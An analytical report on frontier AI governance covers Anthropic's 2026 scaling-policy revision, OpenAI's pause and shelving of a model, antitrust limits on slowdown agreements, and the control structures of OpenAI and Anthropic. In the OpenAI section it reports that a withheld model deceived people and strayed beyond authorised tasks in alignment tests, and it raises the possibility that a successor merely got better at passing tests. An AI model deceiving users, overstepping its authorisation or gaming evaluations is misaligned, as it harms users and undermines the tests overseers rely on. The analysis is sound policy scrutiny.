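Anthropic largely kept to this policy for more than two years. To comply, it built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on stricter protections called ASL-3. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. It also disclosed some lapses from the policy's first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

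In the same month that Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it publicly. The change may have been a sensible correction, but it also made the promise easier to keep.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026. These are the main differences between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

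| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't yet protect a model as well as its danger requires | Use equally strong temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is good enough. | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | The same | Delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as the lead lasts |
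| Every serious rival has strong protections | The same | Delay until Anthropic's protections are as good |
| A serious rival lacks such protections | Anthropic may lower its own requirements if it admits the overall danger and presses the US government to act | No promise to delay |

The old promise already had an exception in a footnote (bottom row), so Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that the company never promised to stop while a reckless rival carried on.

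Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a rival that was creating a serious risk. Under the new policy, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that all its serious rivals are careful. Most of the time a company has neither kind of evidence, because it can't see inside its competitors. Under that uncertainty, the old policy required a pause, but the new one doesn't. The new promises to delay also apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

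These conditions closely resemble the result of the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a team takes full precautions when its lead is large enough and skimps on them when a rival is close behind.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped, it said, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Firstpost. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of the same report, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

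The company gave three further reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests were much less conclusive than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models arrived before they finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, it thought some of the protections it would need next might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

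That last point is the strongest, since nobody should promise something impossible. But a promise to pause requires a company to stop if it can't build the protection. Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly this situation, and it withdrew the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought that revoking the promise openly showed more integrity than quietly breaking it later. Stelling and colleagues similarly write that xAI and Google DeepMind didn't explain why they weakened their frameworks in 2025, whereas Anthropic published its reasons at length.

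The revision also added some checks. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it wants to proceed with a dangerous model partly because rivals are creating similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside reviewer must comment publicly when a report on the most capable models leaves out important information. In April Anthropic gave the trust a say in choosing that reviewer. In July it loosened a different rule and now must show the full reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

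Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online, so anyone can verify the change in wording, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would ever have paused under the old policy. Anyone who trusted the company because of its promise to pause was relying on a commitment that management could remove with the board's approval. Amodei may have been sincere in both 2023 and 2026, but his sincerity didn't make the promise last, because he came to believe that keeping it would do harm.

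### OpenAI holds back a model

The Index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it missed OpenAI's decisions that summer and autumn, which support the case for trusting company leaders. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI did not wait for an agreement, and both companies were preparing to go public.

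The pause was also short. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be critically dangerous. It limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI's decision later that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because the company had paid to build the model and gave up the revenue from selling it. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A later model,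 GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale and that customers waited until November for the next version, but not what the tests found or what standard OpenAI had set. They also can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better or is only better at passing the tests.

A selfish company might also have shelved the model, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. The decision is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that Altman would stop one that customers were eager to buy and that endangered only other people.

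Safety promises would be harder to keep if a company had a useful, obedient and very profitable model that raised the risk of a pandemic, and a rival was about to release something similar. No company has publicly faced that situation. The evidence so far suggests that companies accept delays of weeks or a few months, but rewrite promises that might require them to stop indefinitely.

### The calls to slow down

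In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, several of the leaders who had declined to promise a unilateral pause said the whole industry should slow down. Amodei's essay made the most detailed proposal. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the proposal as having three layers, each requiring more cooperation than the last.

Amodei committed at once to giving outside evaluators access, a step Anthropic could take alone. He also wanted the leading companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He hoped for agreements with authoritarian states too, including China. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit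 on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Both sides could still deter each other with fewer missiles, and he argued that countries would similarly give up little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The comparison is weak on verification, because measuring how quickly a model is improving its successor in a data centre would be much harder for an inspector than counting missile silos was by satellite.

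Altman, who matched the commitment on evaluators, welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law before working on safety. That fits his promise at Dreamforce to slow or stop if necessary. Elon Musk agreed that development should slow. He had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, the same month he incorporated xAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told Bloomberg in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

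Anthropic and OpenAI each committed on its own to more outside scrutiny, but slowing down depended mostly on agreements that didn't exist. A company that gives evaluators access loses some secrecy and convenience, but much less than it would lose by falling behind. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press suspected that the two companies were also trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). That may be true, but a leader who sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would have to say much the same thing.

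### Why rivals can't simply agree

Even if the chief executives all intended to keep it, a private agreement to delay releasing their models could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Such a delay would give customers less choice and might raise prices, as a cartel would.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court said it couldn't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Judges have good reason to be suspicious of such claims, because companies that can agree to delay a dangerous product can also agree to delay a safety device. In 1969 the US government accused the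 big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need to prove that the companies agreed to something, and similar public statements aren't enough on their own. Still, companies that lose such a case pay three times the damages, so their lawyers may stop them from talking to each other even if the lawsuit is weak.

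For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether companies should get an antitrust waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private deal between AI companies to slow down, but it does not justify doing nothing. Any company may slow down by itself, as OpenAI did in August. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that limits all of them, because courts protect joint appeals to the government. Such a law would be a form of outside governance, but it would be politically difficult to pass because President Trump has pushed back against a slowdown.

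### Two careful leaders in a race

Several people could all want to slow down and still keep going, even if none of them cares about money or fame, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that two companies are level, and that the chief executive of one of them wants only to avoid a disaster. He thinks the other company is less careful than his own. He judges the chance of disaster as follows:

| | The rival slows down | The rival carries on |
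|---|---|---|
| He slows down | 5% | 25% |
| He carries on | 15% | 20% |

If the rival slows down, he should too, because that cuts the danger from 15 per cent to 5. If the rival carries on, slowing down would raise the danger from 20 per cent to 25, because the less careful company would then be in front. With these numbers, he should slow down if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that his rival will.

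Now suppose the rival's chief executive has the same motives and sees the situation the same way, and each puts that chance at one in five. He expects a 21 per cent chance of disaster if he slows down and 19 per cent if he carries on, so he carries on, and she does the same. They end up with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, although both would have preferred 5 per cent and neither has behaved selfishly.

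More integrity wouldn't help these two leaders, because they already have as much as anyone could ask for. They lack a reason to believe each other, and an inspector who could confirm that both companies had slowed down would be enough. But a leader who would accept more than ten extra percentage points of danger to come first would carry on even if he were certain that his rival had stopped. Only a penalty or a legal limit would change his mind. From outside, he looks just like the careful leader, since both say they can't slow down alone.

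Anthropic seems to accept much of this reasoning. It had withdrawn its own promise to pause, but in the 2026 version of its policy it recommended that third parties be able to require one. It wrote that the best way to put its recommendations for the industry into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

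The argument against slowing down alone also depends on the belief that the rival is less careful, which deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Suppose the chief executive in the example thought the other company was as careful as his own. The danger if he alone slowed down would then be 15 per cent, the same as if only the rival did. Slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival decided, and he could do it without an agreement, a waiver or a treaty.

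People tend to think well of their own company and badly of its competitors. If the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each believe the other's company is more reckless, at least one of them is wrong. Neither can find out which by examining his own conscience, but an evaluator with access to both companies might be able to tell.

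## Have ownership structures held at OpenAI and Anthropic?

A company's managers can rewrite a safety framework in a few weeks, but changing who controls the company usually takes longer because shareholders have to vote on it and state officials can object if a charity is involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both set up unusual structures partly to make it difficult to change their minds later. Both changed those structures when they needed more money than the old ones could easily attract, OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026.

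### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, whose founding certificate said it was not for anyone's private gain. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company to bring in investors, but left the nonprofit in charge. By late 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led the next round, could cut its investment sharply if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

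On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have satisfied its investors. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would give up control of the company and its AI in exchange for shares. The shares would have made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world and paid for work in health care, education and science.

To hand control to its own investors, OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object, because they can sue a charity's directors for selling its assets too cheaply. Kathy Jennings had jurisdiction in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta had it in California, where OpenAI operates. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board replied that OpenAI wasn't for sale, but the offer would have made it hard to defend giving investors control for a much lower price.

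Some opponents thought the nonprofit shouldn't give up control of OpenAI at any price. In *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the two attorneys general in April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers argued that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that it did this by controlling the company. On this view, OpenAI resembled a charity founded to protect a forest, which can't sell the trees to a logging company and give the money to schools. The best reply is that a nonprofit that can't pay for computers will soon have no frontier AI to control.

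On 5 May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the nonprofit would stay in control and that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, kept the nonprofit in control and abolished the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation's power to appoint and remove directors comes from a special class of shares, so the foundation would keep that power even if new investors diluted its stake.

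The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps. In an invented example, the caps would have let investors collect $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms but would get $208 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old terms but would get $1.3 trillion under the new ones, plus any gain from a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, but worse in the extreme case that the caps were meant for.

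The attorneys general obtained more from OpenAI on safety than on money. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than Delaware's usual rule for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance competing interests. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

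The foundation's Safety and Security Committee gained the most useful power. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's agreement with California, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's own thresholds. So a committee that Altman doesn't appoint can overrule him before a model is released. But OpenAI presented both its August 2026 pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as company decisions, so outsiders can't tell from either whether the committee would stop a launch that Altman wanted.

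The committee's independence is also weaker than its powers. When OpenAI restructured, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the commercial board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The committee's other three members sat on both boards, so they could approve the budget for a launch as company directors and then decide as committee members whether to halt the launch.

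Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she also said that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The attorneys general had anticipated this problem and gave the foundation a year to find at least two directors who weren't also directors of the company. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

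Two independent directors can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the rest of the board. The foundation also gains 26 cents from every dollar added to OpenAI's value, so even a director with no shares has a reason to favour a launch, because it could bring in more money for charity.

### Will the settlement last?

Jesse Fried, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, doubts that the terms are final. He told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the structure make it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. His worry is plausible because investors brought about the last restructuring in much the same way, by making their money conditional on it.

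Ben & Jerry's had an earlier version of this problem. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee over that board's objections. The board sued, but they settled and the sale stood. A mission board that doesn't control the company can end up contesting a decision the owner has already carried out. OpenAI's foundation is in a stronger position because it can replace the company's directors, provided its own directors are willing to do so.

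Musk's lawsuit was another attempt to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped fund, and asked the court, among other things, to undo the restructuring. In May 2026 the jury found that he had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit because he missed a deadline, so the verdict left the restructuring in place without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had kept their promises to the charity. Musk was also a poor representative of the public because he had a rival AI company to promote. If a donor with his money and lawyers can lose this way, enforcing the nonprofit's purpose depends mainly on the attorneys general, who are politicians that voters can replace but OpenAI can't.

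OpenAI's structure held in the sense that the nonprofit can still dismiss the company's board. But OpenAI had announced that it would give up that control, and changed course during talks with officials who could have taken it to court. An ordinary company would not have needed those officials' consent, which counts in favour of nonprofit control, though their involvement also counts against the idea that such control can replace outside governance.

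### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has no charity at the top, so no attorney general had a comparable say in its listing. It is a public benefit corporation with a separate trust that chooses directors. Each class of its shares carries a different mix of money and power, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
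|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own wealth | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
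| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic has only one Class F share and one Class T share. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent, and each founder could give away 98 per cent of their own shares and still keep a say in how the group votes. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, and Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5 per cent of the company into a charitable fund. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, the body that chooses Anthropic's directors doesn't get richer when the share price rises.

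The founders can direct their Class F votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose no four of the seven founders can agree on a shareholder proposal, and 60 per cent of the Class A votes favour it. The founders' votes then also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes, as it would have without them.

The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Bebchuk and Kastiel wanted founders' extra votes to expire after a fixed number of years, but this rule depends on how many founders remain, so the votes could last for decades. If only three founders remained, two would form a majority and could cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. Those two might be Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

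After that, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Many companies once used this arrangement to deter hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one annual meeting to replace the board. Most large American companies have since dropped it so that shareholders can hold directors to account every year. Anthropic is evidently more worried about a bad buyer than about a complacent board. The trust's share has no expiry date.

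### The founders as stewards

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, quoted by KSL, that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The argument behind this claim is partly about who else would have the votes, not only about the founders' character. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. The Class F share prevents impatient shareholders with a majority from electing the remaining directors or passing resolutions demanding faster releases.

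Investors have often done well from such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Shares of companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares of single-class companies trailed by 2.4 points. Cremers and colleagues found that the advantage later turned into a discount, so three years is too short to settle the matter.

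For the defence, it is harder to explain why the founders need protection from investors when the trust already elects most of the board. The answer depends on who could abolish the trust before the listing.

### Who can override the trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the trust in 2023, described it as an experiment. For that reason, the arrangement included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement.

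That silence led to the best-known criticism of the structure, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published in 2024 by *AI Lab Watch*, a site that monitors the companies. It argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If Amazon, Google and a few others could reach the threshold together, the trust would last only as long as they tolerated it. This could be true even if everyone acted in good faith, because it is hard to write rules that let a few trustees defy people with billions of dollars at stake.

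A follow-up post on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* gave some of the missing numbers. At one stage, the change required either 75 per cent of the general votes, excluding the trust's own share, or the agreement of the founders and majorities of two groups of investors. The thresholds were due to become stricter later. As of June 2026, a supermajority of investors could still end the trust, according to Fortune.

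By the autumn the position was less clear. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, loops (2026) examined Anthropic's charter, as amended in September, and found no way to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, concluding that any override must be in the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also complained about secrecy four days before the filing, because investors were considering shares in a company whose trust could block important decisions under terms they hadn't seen.

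Anthropic then published the agreements with the trust and the founders as exhibits to its filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

| When | Who could change or end the trust's powers against its wishes |
|---|---|
| From 2023 | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |
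| September 2026 charter, before listing | Nobody under the charter alone, though the unpublished trust agreement may have allowed it |
| After listing | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The best argument for the Class F share is that outside investors now hold at most 49.9 per cent of the general votes, so they can't assemble a majority unless some founders help or the founders deadlock. In 2024, critics feared that Amazon and Google would abolish the trust to speed up a release, and the listing has made abolishing it much harder.

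But the trust was also supposed to check the founders, and they can now overrule it if the employees agree. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, so the votes belong to people who work for the founders' company, and many of them own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed. The employees could still refuse to overrule the trust, because Anthropic has attracted many people who care about safety, and two of them publicly agreed with Coxon in September. If Bengio persuades such people to leave, he will also change who votes on the trust's future.

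In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated a board that had the law on its side. Anthropic has given roughly the same coalition a legal way to prevail. This is arguably realistic, since staff who can vote have less need to threaten to quit, and a formal vote is slower and more public than private phone calls over a weekend. But it also means that Anthropic's trust is weakest in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's board lost.

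### Four decisions

On the seven-seat board, the trust elects four directors and the founders' share normally elects the other three.

If the trustees wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, they would need four votes on the board, which the four directors elected by the trust could provide. If one of those directors hesitated, the trust could replace that director and try again. The founders couldn't stop this with their 50.1 per cent of the votes, because those votes can't change who holds the four seats. On this point the structure is stronger than Meta's or SpaceX's, where the chief executive's votes can choose the board.

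The trust loses its majority if it leaves a seat empty, which has happened. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, traced the sequence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, had given directors chosen by the trust a majority, well before the target of September 2027. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. His seat was still vacant in early October, according to loops, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei presumably couldn't have used that vote to save his own job, but he could have used it on a release. For at least four months, while Anthropic prepared its listing, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but left the seat empty.

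Blocking a release is harder than dismissing the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites the prospectus to show that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can influence a launch mainly through its power over directors. If management planned to release a dangerous model within a week, the trustees would have to learn of the plan, persuade their chosen directors to intervene, and perhaps replace some of them before the release. Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would help with a sale or a handover but less clearly with an ordinary product launch.

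Anthropic's safety policy requires the trust's approval when the company cites rivals' models as a reason to proceed with a dangerous model of its own, but the company can revise that policy. An agreement with a state gives OpenAI's safety committee a clearer power to halt a release.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both had the trust's backing, and neither came from AI research. Their experience could be useful, particularly Narasimhan's experience with drugs that need a regulator's approval. But on technical questions they would depend heavily on the staff who wrote the reports.

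The third decision is replacing a trustee. Directors have no vote on this under the rules Anthropic published before the listing. Trustees serve for one year and elect their successors, so neither the chief executive nor the public can simply dismiss one who objects. The founders helped to choose the original trustees, and each group has chosen the next. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust was meant to reduce the need to judge one chief executive's character, and it does so partly by asking outsiders to judge five other people. That is still an improvement if the five are hard to corrupt all at once. The one-year term weakens them somewhat, because colleagues who find a trustee difficult can wait for the term to end and elect someone else.

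The seven directors have less power over dissolving the trust than over any other decision, and a board vote wouldn't be enough to do it. On Mowshowitz's reading, overruling the trustees requires both the founders and the employees. A public shareholder can't do it, and neither can the four directors the trust elected. KSL reports that if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But these provisions are a weak substitute for the trust, because Delaware law gives directors so much room to balance that purpose against others.

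### What the trustees bring

A strong legal power is of little use if the people who hold it don't notice problems or don't want to act. In late October the trust had four members and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined over the summer, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security, joined shortly before the filing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of them owns shares in Anthropic.

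Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members' careers support his view. The prospectus lists AI safety as one of four kinds of expertise, but none of the members became known for work in it. Bernanke may be better prepared than he seems, because he handled a crisis in which every large bank thought it was being prudent. But Weiss's worry that disinterested outsiders may miss technical dangers applies here.

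The trustees and Anthropic's founders have not disagreed in public so far. In February 2026 the board voted unanimously to drop the company's general promise to pause, so the directors the trust had elected voted with the founders. They may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether those directors agreed with the founders or deferred to them until the trustees and founders disagree about something in public.

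Anthropic has made the trust a little more visible. The company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary by the trust. A trustee who wanted to object would now have a natural place to do so.

Enforcement remains a gap in Anthropic's structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explained that the company and stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the trust agreement. If trustees neglected the mission to please the company and its shareholders, those parties would be the least likely to sue. OpenAI's foundation has more conflicts of interest, but two attorneys general oversee it.

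### Money as a vote

Investors without votes can still influence a company by deciding when to pay. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Several of its suppliers bought shares. Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google paid about $10 billion, and Anthropic could later request another $10 billion from it, subject to conditions.

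Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can tie funding to revenue targets, although Anthropic blacked out the targets. If the board held back a profitable model for six months, the company might miss a target and lose billions under a contract it has already signed. That could put pressure on the directors without anyone threatening them. With more than $100 billion in the bank, Anthropic could probably absorb such a loss. It would have less choice once it had spent that money, when its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion in total, will matter more than they do now.

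*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) warns that people whose money or talent OpenAI or Anthropic can't do without may pull the company back towards profit, whatever its charter says. The Class F share removes the investors' votes but not this kind of influence. Almost any voting rule would also leave that influence in place, even one that gave the trust every seat on the board.

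### Companies with no mission body

At Meta, Zuckerberg holds roughly 60 per cent of the votes. The directors can legally dismiss him, but he can replace them, and no foundation or trust has authority over him. SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's company xAI in February 2026, has a similar arrangement, with extra votes that give Musk a majority. xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024, a few months before Musk filed the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose.

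| Company | Who chooses the directors | Mission body above the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders normally three | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's votes | None |
| SpaceX | Musk's votes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, where two founders hold most of the votes | None |

Google DeepMind's leader has less control than any of these chief executives. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with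 its other main AI laboratory and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both.

Hassabis may be a scientist who cares more about discovery than money, as defenders of trusted leadership often say, but he works for Google's chief executive, who can overrule or replace him. Relying on Hassabis's integrity also means relying on that of Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, who hold most of the votes at its parent company and rarely speak in public about AI safety.

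## Can outside bodies do better?

Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta and Musk at SpaceX, so a check on either man has to come from outside the company. But regulators and auditors also make mistakes, and governments can abuse powers that no company has, so these outside bodies deserve as much scrutiny as the chief executives.

### What the laws allow

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, the White House runs a voluntary process for testing models' cyber risks and discloses little about it. Three states have passed laws of their own, and the European Union has had enforcement powers under its AI Act since 2 August 2026.

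| Law | Who checks | What they see | What they can stop | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's emergency office; the attorney general can sue | Published safety frameworks and release reports, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | Nothing | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Companies that haven't filed their ownership and contact details or paid their share of costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
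| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An auditor the company hires; the state's emergency agency; the attorney general can sue | The auditor sees unredacted documents | The same as in New York | The same as in New York |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Internal documents and the model itself, including source code | Sales of a model in the EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

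California's law carries a small penalty, but it makes previously non-binding safety promises enforceable. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. However, a promise is enforceable only while it stays in the framework, and the company can change the framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, and it didn't prevent the change.

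New York's act looks a little like a licensing law, because large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It doesn't cover whether a model is safe, but the new office can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

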